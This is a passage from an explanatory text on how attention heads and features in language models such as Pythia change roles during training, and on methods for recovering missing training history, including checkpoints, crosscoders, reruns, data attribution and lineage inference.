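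Yao and colleagues intervened on the model at many checkpoints, so they have better evidence that the two early heads changed in importance than a study of the final weights could provide. The heads may be vestigial for agreement but could still be useful for other tasks. The checkpoints also don't show whether the model needed these heads to develop its final circuit. Testing that would require retraining the model with the heads suppressed.

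## Roles that pass from one component to another during training

When two attention heads in Pythia-1b lost their importance for subject-verb agreement, the model still chose the right verb because another head had taken over their role. A head can also take on a new role, or later layers can start using its output differently. Any of these changes can happen with little effect on the model's performance on a task, so someone who looks only at the model's answers won't notice them.

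### How induction heads form

Induction heads are the best-known case of a component whose formation researchers can date. Suppose a text mentions Marie Curie and later reaches "Marie" again. If each name is one token, a model can predict "Curie" in three steps, which Elhage and colleagues worked out in very small models:

1. At the first "Curie", a previous-token head in an early layer attends to "Marie" and adds to the residual stream the information that "Marie" came just before.
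2. At the second "Marie", an induction head in a later layer looks for a position with that information, so it attends to "Curie".
3. The induction head copies "Curie" forward, which raises its logit.

The mechanism needs both heads, because the induction head has nothing to match until the previous-token head works. Catherine Olsson and colleagues reported in 2022 that induction heads form abruptly, and this dependence may be one reason. They found that small models became better at using earlier text when the heads formed, as measured by how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. Removing the heads reduced this difference.

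*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) reports similar timing in the Pythia models. In most of them, induction heads emerged soon after the model had processed 2 billion tokens, at about step 1,000 of 143,000.

A mechanism that forms early in training may not last. In 2023 Aaditya Singh and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of labelled images. A model could label the last image by finding a matching example earlier in the sequence, which is a form of in-context learning, or by remembering the label from training. The models first learned to use the sequence and later relied on memory, even as their training loss kept falling. Both strategies give the right answer on the training data, so the researchers could detect the switch only by testing the models on sequences where memory could not help.

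### Induction heads that take up another role

Language models can also learn a task from examples in the prompt. Given "hot → cold, tall → short, wet →", a model may answer "dry". Simple induction can't produce this answer, because "wet" hasn't occurred before. Researchers have found other heads whose output represents the task itself, such as giving the opposite of a word. Adding this output, called a function vector, to a run without examples can make the model perform the task.

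In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. To measure induction, they gave each model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50. A head's induction score is the share of its attention that goes from each repeated token to the token that followed it the first time.

A head's function vector score is how much the model's output for the right answer rises when the head's output is replaced with its average over prompts containing ten correct examples of a task. The replacement is made on prompts where the answers in the examples have been shuffled, so that the prompts no longer demonstrate the task.

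In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2% for both induction score and function vector score. In the other five, the two top groups overlapped by 5–15%. But the scores were related. In most models, function vector heads had higher induction scores than at least 90% of all heads, and induction heads likewise had higher function vector scores than at least 90% of all heads.

This relation had probably misled earlier researchers. Ablating induction heads did reduce accuracy on tasks with examples, but mostly because some of those heads were also function vector heads. When Yin and Steinhardt spared the top function vector heads, ablating induction heads in models with more than a billion weights reduced accuracy about as little as ablating random heads. Ablating function vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy a lot. On Olsson and colleagues' measure,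 however, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in most of the larger models. Researchers had called both capacities "in-context learning", but a head can matter for one and not the other.

In the checkpoints, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function vector heads had started as induction heads, and their induction scores fell as their function vector scores rose. No head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction helps a model learn the more complex function vector mechanism.

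No head changed from a function vector head into an induction head, but this is weak evidence for this idea because there were hardly any function vector heads when induction heads were forming. Some heads might also be well placed to gather information from earlier text, which would make them good candidates for both roles even if neither role helped the other develop. Researchers could test the idea by suppressing induction early in training and checking whether function vector heads still form.

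### A different head takes over

In Pythia-1b, Yao and colleagues found that a head in an earlier layer took over subject-verb agreement. They measured the model's preference for the right verb as the logarithm of how many times more probable it was than the wrong one. At the end of training, the average preference was 3.48. Replacing the output of head 7 in layer 13 with its average reduced it to 1.15. The head's necessity was therefore

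(3.48 − 1.15) / 3.48 = 0.67

Replacing the head's output with its output from a sentence that had a plural subject instead of a singular one, or the reverse, moved the preference from 3.48 to −1.25. Changing the subject itself moved it to −3.48, so replacing this one head's output had 68% of that effect.

At step 2,000, verb agreement depended almost entirely on heads 7 and 2 in layer 15, the model's last layer. By step 18,000, the head in layer 13 was the most important, although head 2 in layer 15 still carried some of the signal. The model's preference for the right verb rose only slightly, from 3.21 at step 2,000 to 3.48 at the end.

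Judging by the ten smaller models, such changes are common. The models' median preference was 3.35 at step 2,000 and 3.39 at the end of training, but none had the same three leading heads at both points.

Many of the important neurons stayed the same during training, but their effects came to pass through a different attention head. To find which head carried the effect of a neuron at the subject's position, Yao and colleagues changed the neuron's activation, then repeated the change while holding fixed what one head received from that position. Any part of the effect that disappeared must have passed through that head. Early in training, the neurons acted mainly through a head in layer 15. Later, many acted through both that head and one in layer 13, and by the end most acted mainly through the layer 13 head.

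Yao and colleagues suggest that the early circuit may have been scaffolding for the later one, but they don't explain why the role moved. The new head's position might be an advantage, because neurons in layers 14 and 15 can use the output of a head in layer 13. In Pythia models, the attention heads and neurons in a layer work in parallel, so no neuron can use the output of a head in the last layer. The small circuit that the researchers extracted from the finished model includes eight neurons from layers 14 and 15. Checkpoints can show that the head and these neurons became important over the same period, but not that the head's position caused the change.

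### When removing a head starts to help

A head's contribution can also change sign. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) examined how all 154 public checkpoints of Pythia-1B complete strings of nested brackets, where each closing bracket must match the most recent open one. They measured performance by the contrast, the logit of the correct closing bracket minus that of a wrong one.

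The table shows how much zero-ablating each of three heads in layer 7 reduced contrast on strings with two types of bracket. A negative number means the ablation improved contrast.

| Head | Step 1,000 | Step 3,000 | Step 5,000 | Step 32,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 2 | −0.01 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Head 4 | 0.28 | −0.14 | 0.11 | −0.24 | −0.05 |
| Head 5 | −0.01 | 0.24 | 0.14 | −0.08 | −0.03 |

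Head 4 mattered most at step 1,000, head 5 at step 3,000 and head 2 at the later steps shown. By step 32,000, removing head 4 or head 5 improved the contrast. Head 4's effect changed sign several times, so the role didn't simply pass from one head to the next. The improvements at the final step are small, so they are better evidence that heads 4 and 5 no longer help with this task than that they harm it.

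If a head's contribution to the right answer's score changes sign during training, the head itself may not have changed. Suppose a head outputs 2 and a later component multiplies this by 1 before adding it to the score. If training changes the multiplier to −0.5, the head's contribution goes from 2 to −1, even though the head's weights and output haven't changed.

Ji and colleagues have some evidence that a model's sensitivity to a component's weights can change largely because of changes elsewhere in the network. For 33 components, they measured how strongly the model's predictions changed when they slightly altered a component's weights. This sensitivity rose and fell during training. To find out why, they built hybrid networks that combined weights from two successive checkpoints in a series of 28. On average, the component's own weights accounted for 21% of the change in sensitivity,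 earlier parts of the network for 35%, and later parts, together with the rest of the component's own layer, for 44%.

Sensitivity isn't the same as a role, and the hybrids were mismatched networks that sometimes predicted noticeably worse. But changes in sensitivity tended to accompany changes in the effect of ablating a component, though much of this association was a trend across the whole model. The result makes it plausible that a head often gains or loses importance mainly because other components change.

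The eight heads in the first layer reorganised in a different way. At step 32,000, ablating all eight together lowered the contrast by 2.80 on strings with four types of bracket, but the effects of ablating them one at a time added up to 0.08. By the end of training, the joint effect was 1.56 and the separate effects added up to 1.33. Losing any one head had therefore made little difference at first while the others remained, but later the heads contributed more independently. The intact model's contrast was almost the same at both checkpoints, 3.55 and 3.54, although its accuracy fluctuated in between.

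These figures are hard to interpret because they come from zero ablation. In a similar test on the finished model, setting the outputs of the eight heads to zero lowered the contrast by 1.78, but replacing them with their average at each position in the string lowered it by only 0.14. So zero ablation mostly removed an output that doesn't depend on which brackets the string contains. The change late in training may have been in how much each head contributed to that output rather than in how the heads processed brackets.

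### Attention patterns and importance

Researchers sometimes date a head's role by when its characteristic attention pattern appears. If the pattern is a good guide, the head should start to matter when the pattern forms. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, tested this in three language models by identifying groups of heads by their pattern in the finished model, such as attending to the previous token or to the first token of the text, then ablating the same heads at earlier checkpoints.

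Selectivity measures how much more attention a head pays to its characteristic target than to other positions, and Xu counted a pattern as formed at 30 or above. To judge an ablation, Xu compared it with ablations of five random sets of heads of the same size:

z = (effect of ablating the group − average effect of the random sets) / standard deviation of the random sets' effects

If the group matters, z should be positive for loss and negative for accuracy.

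| Model and step | Heads | Selectivity | z for loss | z for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, step 256 | First-token | 1.0 | −1.8 | +0.9 |
| Pythia 1B, step 512 | Previous-token | 74 | −5.4 | +1.4 |
| Pythia 1B, step 1,000 | First-token | 3.1 | +2.6 | −1.9 |
| OLMo 1B, step 1,000 | First-token | 0.6 | +0.4 | −6.1 |

At step 512, the previous-token heads in Pythia 1B already had a strong attention pattern, but ablating them improved the loss. Xu calls this form without function. The first-token heads in OLMo 1B showed the reverse, function without form. At step 1,000 they hardly attended to the first token, but ablating them reduced accuracy. In OLMoE, the selectivity of the first-token heads rose from about 30 to 187 between two checkpoints, but the effect of ablating them on accuracy hardly changed.

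The previous-token result fits the order in which an induction mechanism has to develop. Step 512 corresponds to about a billion tokens, and Tigges and colleagues found that induction heads usually emerge after 2 billion. The previous-token heads may therefore have formed before any induction heads could use their output. If so, training can't have strengthened them for that use, but they may have lowered the loss in some other way on texts that the ablation test didn't cover.

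The finding that heads can matter before their pattern forms is less secure. The ablation is evidence that the first-token heads in OLMo 1B already mattered at step 1,000, but not that they were doing what they do in the finished model. Their role could have changed as the pattern formed. In Hu and colleagues' terms, Xu measured causal relevance, not causal role. The evidence that these heads mattered is also mixed, since the loss after ablating them hardly differed from the loss after random ablations. With only five random sets, the standard deviation is a rough estimate, and Xu warns that z can be very large just because the random sets happen to have similar effects.

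Even with these reservations, the results are evidence against using the attention pattern alone to determine when a head took on a role. A researcher also needs to ablate the heads at each checkpoint to find out what they contribute.

### The same algorithm with different heads

A model might follow the same sequence of steps even if roles move between its heads. Tigges and colleagues tested this in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, on four tasks that included choosing the right name and making verbs agree with their subjects. At each checkpoint, they looked for the smallest set of connections, or circuit, that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance on a task. They then scored the heads in each circuit for behaviours that earlier research had described.

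One task was to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. Successor heads, which raise the score of the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", help with this task. Their characteristic behaviour emerged early in training and later weakened, but the models didn't get worse at the task. Tigges and colleagues suggest that fewer heads may have been contributing, each with a larger effect.

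In Pythia-160m, which has 144 attention heads, the same number as GPT-2 small, some heads that performed a function at one stage of training later performed it weakly or not at all. Different heads could carry out the same step at different times, but the overall algorithm for the name task stayed the same. Circuits in larger models tended to be more stable, though some parts still changed late in training.

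The most detailed evidence for a stable algorithm comes from the name task, and its strength depends on how specifically the algorithm is described. Any model that gets agreement right must somehow carry the subject's number to the verb, so finding this at two checkpoints is weak evidence that the algorithm stayed the same. The description of the name task algorithm is more informative because a model could have solved the task differently. For example, it could directly identify a name that occurs only once, instead of detecting the repeated name and shifting attention away from it.

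The same kind of head can also affect the answer differently in models that use similar algorithms. Copy suppression heads lower the score of a word that appeared earlier in the text if the model is already about to predict it. In GPT-2 small, such heads lower the right name's score on the name task, but Tigges and colleagues found that in the Pythia models they help with the task by lowering the wrong name's score.

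### What the head's function is

On the causal-role view, a head can have different functions at different times. Head 7 in layer 15 of Pythia-1b carried the subject's number at step 2,000 but no longer did so to any important degree by the end of training. These two statements don't conflict, because they describe different versions of the network. The view therefore implies that a function claim should specify the checkpoint. Post-training changes the weights again, so an ablation of the pretrained model may not describe the one people use. Tigges and colleagues raise this concern about circuit research in general, though they studied only pretraining.

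Anyone who defines a component's function by its history has to decide which part of the history counts. For example, a head may form as an induction head and later become a function vector head. If its function is still the one it first formed for, it is now malfunctioning. That would be an odd description, because the change made the model better at learning from examples. The modern-history account avoids this result. If training has recently kept the head for its contribution to tasks with examples, that contribution is its current function.

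A head is harder to classify when its role changes because other components have changed. Suppose later layers start using a head's output for a new task while the head's own weights hardly change. The head immediately has a new causal role. On the selected-effect account, it has a new function only if the new use explains its present weights, and so far the earlier use explains them. If the new use later keeps weight decay from shrinking those weights, the modern-history account could count it as a function. The weights might look the same before and after this happens, so they might not reveal whether the head has gained a new function.

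One can also attribute the function to a step in the algorithm and treat heads as performing that step temporarily. The claim "something in this model copies the remaining name" can then stay true when a different head takes over the copying. This approach suits the kind of claim that Biderman and colleagues want from interpretability. It also fits how the loss is determined, since the loss depends on the total signal that reaches the output, whichever heads supply it.

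A step in a model's computation has a function only because components carry it out, and components are what researchers ablate and edit. An engineer who wanted to change how the finished Pythia-1b handles subject-verb agreement would need to know that most of the signal now passes through head 7 in layer 13. Knowing only that the model still carries the subject's number to the verb wouldn't be enough to locate that head, and a circuit map from training step 2,000 would identify the wrong layer.

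Attributing functions to steps also leaves open why training, which maintains a step by changing particular weights, strengthened the head in layer 13 when other heads already performed the step. Strengthening that head may have reduced the loss slightly further, allowed a solution with smaller weights under weight decay, or helped with other tasks. These explanations would give the head different selected-effect functions, even though its present contribution to agreement is the same under all of them.

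## How much of a missing training history can be recovered

Yao and colleagues could see a head in layer 13 of Pythia-1b take over subject-verb agreement only because the model's developers had published checkpoints. For most models, outsiders have few or no checkpoints, and often no training data. They may still be able to rerun part of the training, trace a component to the data that shaped it, or find traces of earlier training in the final weights. These methods require very different amounts of surviving information, and some can't be used to study single components.

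### Published checkpoints

The Pythia language models have one of the fullest public training records. According to *Pythia* (2023), the paper that introduced them, all the models were trained on the same data in the same order, and researchers can link each checkpoint to the exact data used up to that point. Each model has 154 checkpoints, according to Tigges and colleagues. Eleven come from steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and the other 143 from every thousandth step up to 143,000. A step uses about 2.1 million tokens, so the later checkpoints are about 2.1 billion tokens apart.

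Suppose an attention head in such a model matters to a task only from step 1,200 to step 1,800. The nearest checkpoints are from steps 1,000 and 2,000, and ablating the head at either one has no effect. The checkpoints therefore contain no direct trace of the head's role, but they might contain an indirect one. If the model simply stopped using the head at step 1,800, weight decay would have had only 200 steps to shrink the head's weights by step 2,000. With a step size of 0.0003 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, they would still have 99.4% of their size. A researcher might then find a head that attends in a recognisable pattern but contributes nothing, although a head whose pattern was only ever a side effect of training would look the same.

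If an episode is shorter than the spacing between checkpoints and is equally likely to start at any step, the chance of missing it is:

chance that the episode falls between two checkpoints = 1 − length of episode / spacing

If checkpoints are saved every 1,000 steps, an episode of 600 steps has a 40% chance of falling entirely between two of them, and an episode of 100 steps has a 90% chance. Even when a checkpoint falls within the episode, it shows only that the head mattered at that step. The episode could have started up to 1,000 steps earlier and ended up to 1,000 steps later.

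Other open models have larger gaps, especially early in training. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* compares three models that each use about a billion weights to process a token. The last column of the table gives the first checkpoint at which the paper's main analysis found clear induction heads.

| Model | Earliest public checkpoint (tokens) | End of training (tokens) | Induction heads first found (tokens) |
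|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 2 million | 300 billion | 6 billion |
| OLMo 1B | 2 billion | 3,048 billion | 10 billion |
| OLMoE | 20 billion | 5,117 billion | 20 billion |

OLMoE already had induction heads at its first public checkpoint, so outsiders can't see when or how they formed. The two heads with the strongest induction pattern at that checkpoint had lost it by the end of training. If the public record had started after the two heads lost the pattern, outsiders wouldn't know that they had ever been induction heads.

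Some gaps exist because a study examined only some of the saved checkpoints. The figure of 6 billion tokens for Pythia 1B is too late because the main analysis examined no checkpoint between steps 512 and 3,000. In a separate measurement, the same study found a head well above the threshold for induction at step 1,000, or about 2 billion tokens, which agrees with Tigges and colleagues' result. In OLMo 1B, the share of heads that attend mainly to the first token rose from 7% to 70% between two of the examined checkpoints. The two checkpoints were 70,000 steps apart, so the change could have been sudden or gradual.

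Newer models train for longer, so saving checkpoints at close intervals takes more storage. If the 20 checkpoints in the Olmo 3 study mentioned earlier were evenly spaced, they would also be about 70,000 steps apart. Saving a copy every thousand steps during that model's first pretraining stage would take about 20 terabytes.

Researchers can estimate some of what happened between checkpoints. Public checkpoints usually leave out the optimizer state, but *Weibull Weight-Scale Parameter Evolution under AdamW Training Dynamics* (2026) shows how to work out the optimizer's update from two consecutive copies of the weights:

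update direction = −(new weight − old weight) / step size − decay × old weight

If a weight goes from 0.5 to 0.4999 with the settings above, the first term is 0.33 and the second, which comes from weight decay, is 0.05, so the optimizer's own update direction was about 0.28.

Public checkpoints are rarely consecutive, so the method fits a smooth curve through the saved values of each weight and uses it to estimate the weight's values at two consecutive steps. The test used a 70-million-weight Pythia model whose true optimizer state was available. With checkpoints 250 to 1,000 steps apart, the estimates recovered 92–94% of the true value, compared with 41–51% for a simpler estimate from two checkpoints. The method works for single weights, and so in principle for all the weights of one head, but only where they change smoothly. A curve fitted to the checkpoints at steps 1,000 and 2,000 and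 their neighbours can't show that a head mattered for 600 steps in between.

### Matching features between checkpoints

Unlike an attention head, a direction in activation space has no fixed place that researchers could follow from one checkpoint to the next. One tool for matching directions is a crosscoder, a version of the sparse autoencoder that describes the activations of several checkpoints at once. For a given piece of text, it approximates the activation at checkpoint c as a sum over features:

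activation at c ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ,c

Here fⱼ is how strongly feature j is present in the text, and dⱼ,c is the vector that represents this feature at checkpoint c. The strengths are the same for all checkpoints, but each checkpoint has its own vectors. If a feature exists only at the later checkpoint, its vector at the earlier one should shrink to almost zero. If it exists at both, the crosscoder matches its vector at one checkpoint to its vector at the other.

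*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) applied crosscoders to pairs and triplets of checkpoints, including Pythia checkpoints from 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. It also compared each feature's indirect effect across checkpoints, which shows when the feature mattered as well as when it was present. Some early features responded to particular tokens, while later ones responded to groups such as nouns formed from verbs. This change continued after the model's accuracy had stopped improving. Many low-level features lost their effect by 286 billion tokens, while features that detect grammatical categories gained influence.

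The match becomes less reliable as the gap between checkpoints grows. Replacing the real activations with the crosscoder's approximation mostly raised the loss by less than 0.2. For checkpoints far apart in training, the loss rose by about 0.35, meaning the typical probability of the right token fell by about 30%, and more of the crosscoder's features went unused.

Crosscoders can therefore recover some of the history of a single component, if the component is a feature and the checkpoints exist. But they match features across checkpoints by when the features are active, not by whether one developed from the other. If a feature disappeared soon after the first checkpoint and a new one that responds to the same texts formed later in training, the crosscoder could show the two as a single feature that existed throughout.

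### Running the training again

The most direct way to fill a gap in the training history is to rerun that part of training. A researcher could load the checkpoint from step 1,000, feed the model the original batches in their original order and save a copy at every step. If the rerun is exact, it recovers the missing history of every component, including the head that mattered from step 1,200 to step 1,800.

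An exact rerun needs the optimizer state as well as the weights, data and settings, and it must reproduce the same rounding errors. Computers round each result to a fixed number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. These differences can grow over many updates.

*ZOCheck* (2026) demonstrates exact recovery for zeroth-order fine-tuning, which estimates gradients by nudging the weights and measuring the loss instead of using backpropagation. The researchers interrupted and restored training once in one run and three times in another. After every step, all the weights matched those of an uninterrupted run to the last digit. This is stronger evidence than overlapping loss curves, because two runs can have nearly the same loss with slightly different weights. The result doesn't automatically carry over to large-scale pretraining, which uses backpropagation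 and spreads the calculation over many processors.

When an exact rerun is impossible, researchers can train new models with the same recipe and different seeds. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), which studied how attention heads help models tell apart the senses of ambiguous words, used nine such training runs of Pythia models, each with its own checkpoints. Such runs show what the recipe tends to produce. If induction heads form early in all nine, they probably also formed early in a tenth model whose checkpoints are missing. But nine runs is a small sample. If 28% of possible runs lacked some structure, nine random runs would still all contain it about 5% of the time (0.72⁹ ≈ 0.05).

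Training with new seeds can't show what a particular head did in the original run. Biderman and colleagues cite the ambiguity study's finding that the layers of the most important heads differ between seeds. Even within a layer, the same head number doesn't identify the same head in different runs. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, note that reordering the neurons in a hidden layer changes the list of weights but not what the network computes. The same is true of attention heads, because each head adds its result to the same total. The 12 heads in one layer of GPT-2 small can be in any of 479,001,600 orders without affecting the model's output.

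This symmetry also applies to training. If a researcher swapped the initial weights of two heads in a layer and kept everything else the same, each head would develop as the other had. The initial weights therefore determine which head in a layer takes up a role, and researchers can't use a run with new initial weights to find out which head did so in the original run. They have to match heads between runs by what the heads do. This lets them estimate how often heads of a given kind had an earlier role, but not whether a particular head had one.

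GPT-2 small is a harder case because its training text is not public. Anyone who retrains it has to use different data as well as a different seed, so either could cause a difference between the new model and the original.

### Tracing a component to its training data

Even a copy of the weights from every step would not show directly which training examples shaped a head. Data attribution is meant to identify them, but researchers use the term for two different questions. One is how the model would probably differ if someone removed an example, shuffled the rest and trained again. The other is how the example affected the model that actually exists, given the order in which training happened. Biderman and colleagues complain that researchers often confuse the two, and cite *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) as an example of work on the second.

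The answers can differ even for a single weight. Suppose the weight starts at 0 and each example moves it halfway towards the example's own value, which is 4 for example A and 0 for example B.

| Order | Weight after each step | Final weight without A | Contribution of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 2, then 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B, then A | 0, then 2 | 0 | 2 |

If the real run used A first, A contributed 1 to its final weight. A's average contribution over many retraining runs in random order would be 1.5. Both figures are correct, but only the first is about this run, and it depends on the order of the data. Claims about selected-effect functions depend on how much each example contributed in the actual run.

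A well-known method from 2020, TracIn, started from the actual run. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, proposed following the loss on a test example and adding up its changes whenever training used the example of interest. For one step of plain gradient descent on example z, the fall in the test loss is approximately:

step size × (gradient for the test example · gradient for z)

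The dot means multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding up the results. *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains that a positive result means training on z reduced the test loss. The influence of z on the run is the sum of these terms over every training step that used z.

Few people have the weights from every step, so the practical version adds up the terms at saved checkpoints instead. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) gives the formula as:

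influence of z ≈ (1 / batch size) × Σ over checkpoints c of step size at c × (test gradient at c · gradient for z at c)

If a Pythia model trained on z only once, at step 1,500, the full sum has one term, which requires the weights from that step. No public checkpoint has them, so the term is missing. The checkpoint formula replaces it with terms for steps 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and so on, when the model didn't train on z. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) states the formula's assumption that training uses every example once between one checkpoint and the next. This is reasonable for a small model that goes through its data many times and is saved after each pass, but false for a large model that trains on most of its data once.

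Each missing checkpoint removes another term from the sum. With only the finished model, a single product of gradients remains, a method called GradDot. The finished model may predict both examples well, so that both gradients are close to zero. An example that strongly influenced how a head formed early in training could therefore have a score near zero at the end.

The substitution also changes what the method estimates. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, considers two identical copies of an example. A method that retraces the actual run almost certainly gives them different scores, because training used them at different steps, but the checkpoint formula always gives them the same score. The formula therefore comes closer to estimating an example's expected influence over many possible runs than its influence in the actual run. It also assumes plain gradient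 descent, which developers of large models seldom use.

TracIn concerns the model's loss and not any one component. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, adapted a related method to single attention heads. They replaced the test loss with a score for the head's behaviour, such as how strongly it attends in the way an induction head does, and considered only the head's own weights:

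influence of z on the head = −(gradient of the loss on z) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of the head's score)

H describes how the slope of the loss changes as the weights change. Including it corrects for some weight changes raising the loss much more than others of the same size. Calculating H exactly would take too much computation, so it was approximated.

They applied this to induction heads and previous-token heads in Pythia models with 14 to 160 million weights. For each model they examined all the training data from the period when the heads formed. The examples with the most influence on induction heads were highly repetitive text, such as XML files, LaTeX documents, database entries and meaningless strings that repeat a few characters. In the smallest model, the top 10% of the helpful examples accounted for up to half of the total positive influence.

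Chen, Luo and Pan then checked the scores by retraining with the original settings, seed and data order. The heads formed later or more weakly when they ignored the gradients from the most influential examples (at most 10% of the total), and sooner when they inserted extra copies of those examples. Removing or repeating the same number of random examples had little effect.

Of these methods, this one comes closest to providing evidence about a component's selected-effect function. It estimates whether a training step that lowers the loss on an XML file also strengthens induction in this head. For the smaller Pythia models, the results suggest that much of the early growth of induction heads came from training on markup and code. Someone who discovered such a head using sentences about people might otherwise have assumed that it grew because it helped with names. However, the strengthening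 may still have been a by-product of some other change that lowered the loss on those files.

The retraining also shows that no small set of examples is responsible for the heads. The heads eventually reached similar scores with or without the most influential examples, and induction still increased when the researchers randomly ignored 95% of the training examples. So the method can identify the data that made a head form sooner, but whether a head forms at all seems to depend on repetition throughout the data.

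The method requires the training data in its original order and checkpoints from the right period. Chen, Luo and Pan also applied it to OLMo-2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, but only inspected the top-ranked examples because retraining would have taken too much compute. A researcher could not run the method on the real training data for GPT-2 small.

### Estimating the training data from the weights

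Some researchers try to infer what data a model was trained on without any record of its training. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the mixture of data used in fine-tuning, for example how much was about sport and how much about business. The method requires the weights from before and after fine-tuning and some labelled examples from the same data sources.

WARP first invents a path between the two sets of weights. In the simplest version, it mixes them in different proportions:

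weights at point α = (1 − α) × weights before + α × weights after

Huang and colleagues used 15 values of α between 0 and 1. At each resulting pseudo-checkpoint, they calculated how directly each labelled example would push the weights towards the finished model. If examples about sport consistently push in that direction, the fine-tuning data probably contained a lot of sport. A simple formula, or a small network trained on models with known mixtures, then converts these measurements into proportions.

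Tests of the method used BERT and GPT-2 small, with four collections of text that had three to ten classes each. Each collection supplied 40 different mixtures of 5,000 examples. The table gives the average error in a class's share, where 0.10 means 10 percentage points. The two WARP rows give the best version for each model.

| Method | BERT | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Guess equal shares | 0.154 | 0.154 |
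| Count examples the model seems to have trained on | 0.063 | 0.141 |
| WARP with the simple formula | 0.086 | 0.127 |
| WARP with the small network | 0.046 | 0.104 |
| The small network with real checkpoints | 0.074 | 0.121 |

The results for BERT were good, but for GPT-2 small the typical error was still about two thirds of the error from guessing equal shares. Without the small network, WARP did worse on BERT than counting the examples that the model seemed to have trained on. The small network needs many practice models, here 32 for each test, so the user must be able to fine-tune the starting model repeatedly on data from the same sources.

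Real checkpoints gave worse estimates of the data than invented ones, perhaps because real training is noisy and the invented path is smooth, as Huang and colleagues suggest. A good estimate of the data therefore doesn't show that WARP has reconstructed the real path. If a head mattered only briefly during fine-tuning, its role would be visible along the real path but probably not along a straight line between that path's endpoints.

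WARP also gives no information about single components in its present form, because it compares all the weights together. Someone could try the same calculation on the weights of one head, but Huang and colleagues didn't test this. They also didn't test WARP on pretraining, where the starting weights are random and usually private, or on models that went through several stages of post-training.

### Traces of the data order

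Language models tend to remember recent training data better than older data. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this tendency to test whether one model derives from another. A palimpsest is a reused page that still shows traces of erased writing.

Suppose a developer suspects that a company's chatbot is a modified version of the developer's model. The developer can measure the probability the chatbot assigns to each of many training examples and check whether examples from late in training tend to get higher probabilities. If the developer shuffled the data at random and the chatbot is unrelated, any such tendency should be due to chance. The developer can reduce noise by using an unrelated model to correct for some texts being easier to predict than others.

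Kuditipudi and colleagues applied the test to more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models with 1 to 12 billion weights. In all but six cases, the probability of getting so strong a result by chance was at most about 1 in 100 million. A second version of the test needs only text from the suspect model. A few hundred tokens can be enough if the developer repeats the last part of the original model's training on reshuffled data for comparison. Without any retraining, the test needs several hundred thousand tokens.

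Such small probabilities don't mean that the order is easy to read from the model. The strength of the result depends on the correlation r between training order and probability, and on the number of examples n:

t = r × √((n − 2) / (1 − r²))

With a million examples and a correlation of only 0.01, t is about 10, and the probability of getting such a result by chance is far below one in a billion. But if the values roughly follow a bell curve, guessing that the more probable of two examples came later would be right only about 50.3% of the time. The test can therefore detect the trace of an order that somebody already knows, but it can't reconstruct an unknown order.

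The test also treats the model as a whole. It shows that data seen late in training left a stronger trace, but not where in the network that trace is or whether any particular head contributed to it. For research on components, the test is mainly useful for confirming that a model with a missing training record was derived from a better-documented model.

### Reconstructing model family trees

If a model's parent is known and public, it can serve as a checkpoint. A head that has the same weights in both models got them before the last round of training. But the parent is often unknown. According to Horwitz and colleagues, the model-sharing site Hugging Face had more than 1.5 million models in 2025, of which over 60% had no documentation and fewer than 30% named a parent.

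Showing that two models are related is easier than showing which came first, because the distance between their weights is the same in both directions. In *Witness Overlap*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) solve this by using a third model from the same family. Fine-tuning a parent on two different tasks usually moves its weights in nearly perpendicular directions. If the two changes are equally large and exactly perpendicular, the three models form a triangle with a right angle at the parent and a 45-degree angle at each child. The cosine of the angle is 0 at the parent and 0.71 at each child, so the model with the lowest cosine is the parent.

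In a collection of 176 language models from 16 families, this rule identified the parent in 95.3% of parent-child pairs. One version found the original model in all 16 families. Li and colleagues also tested the method on five fine-tuning chains, and it recovered the order of all five. They checked the results against the models' public descriptions, which may contain mistakes. The rule can fail if two children of the same parent changed in similar ways. If they changed by equal amounts, it fails when the cosine between their changes exceeds 0.5. If one changed only a tenth as much as the other, it fails when the cosine exceeds 0.05.

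Li and colleagues' method needs the weights of all the models, but Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, use only the probabilities that models give to chosen texts. Suppose an original model is trained on mathematics to produce model A, and A is then trained on law to produce model B. B improves on A only in law but improves on the original model in both subjects, which suggests that there was a step between the original and B. A is worse than B on law, so A is unlikely to be B's child. The method scores every possible parent for every model and finds the tree with the highest total score.

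On 25 trees of models, the method identified a model's parent correctly 74% of the time when the researchers tested the models on the actual fine-tuning examples. A random choice would be right about 17% of the time in a tree of seven models. The method assumes that the user knows all the developers' fine-tuning tasks and that no model is missing from the collection. In practice, developers often don't publish intermediate models.

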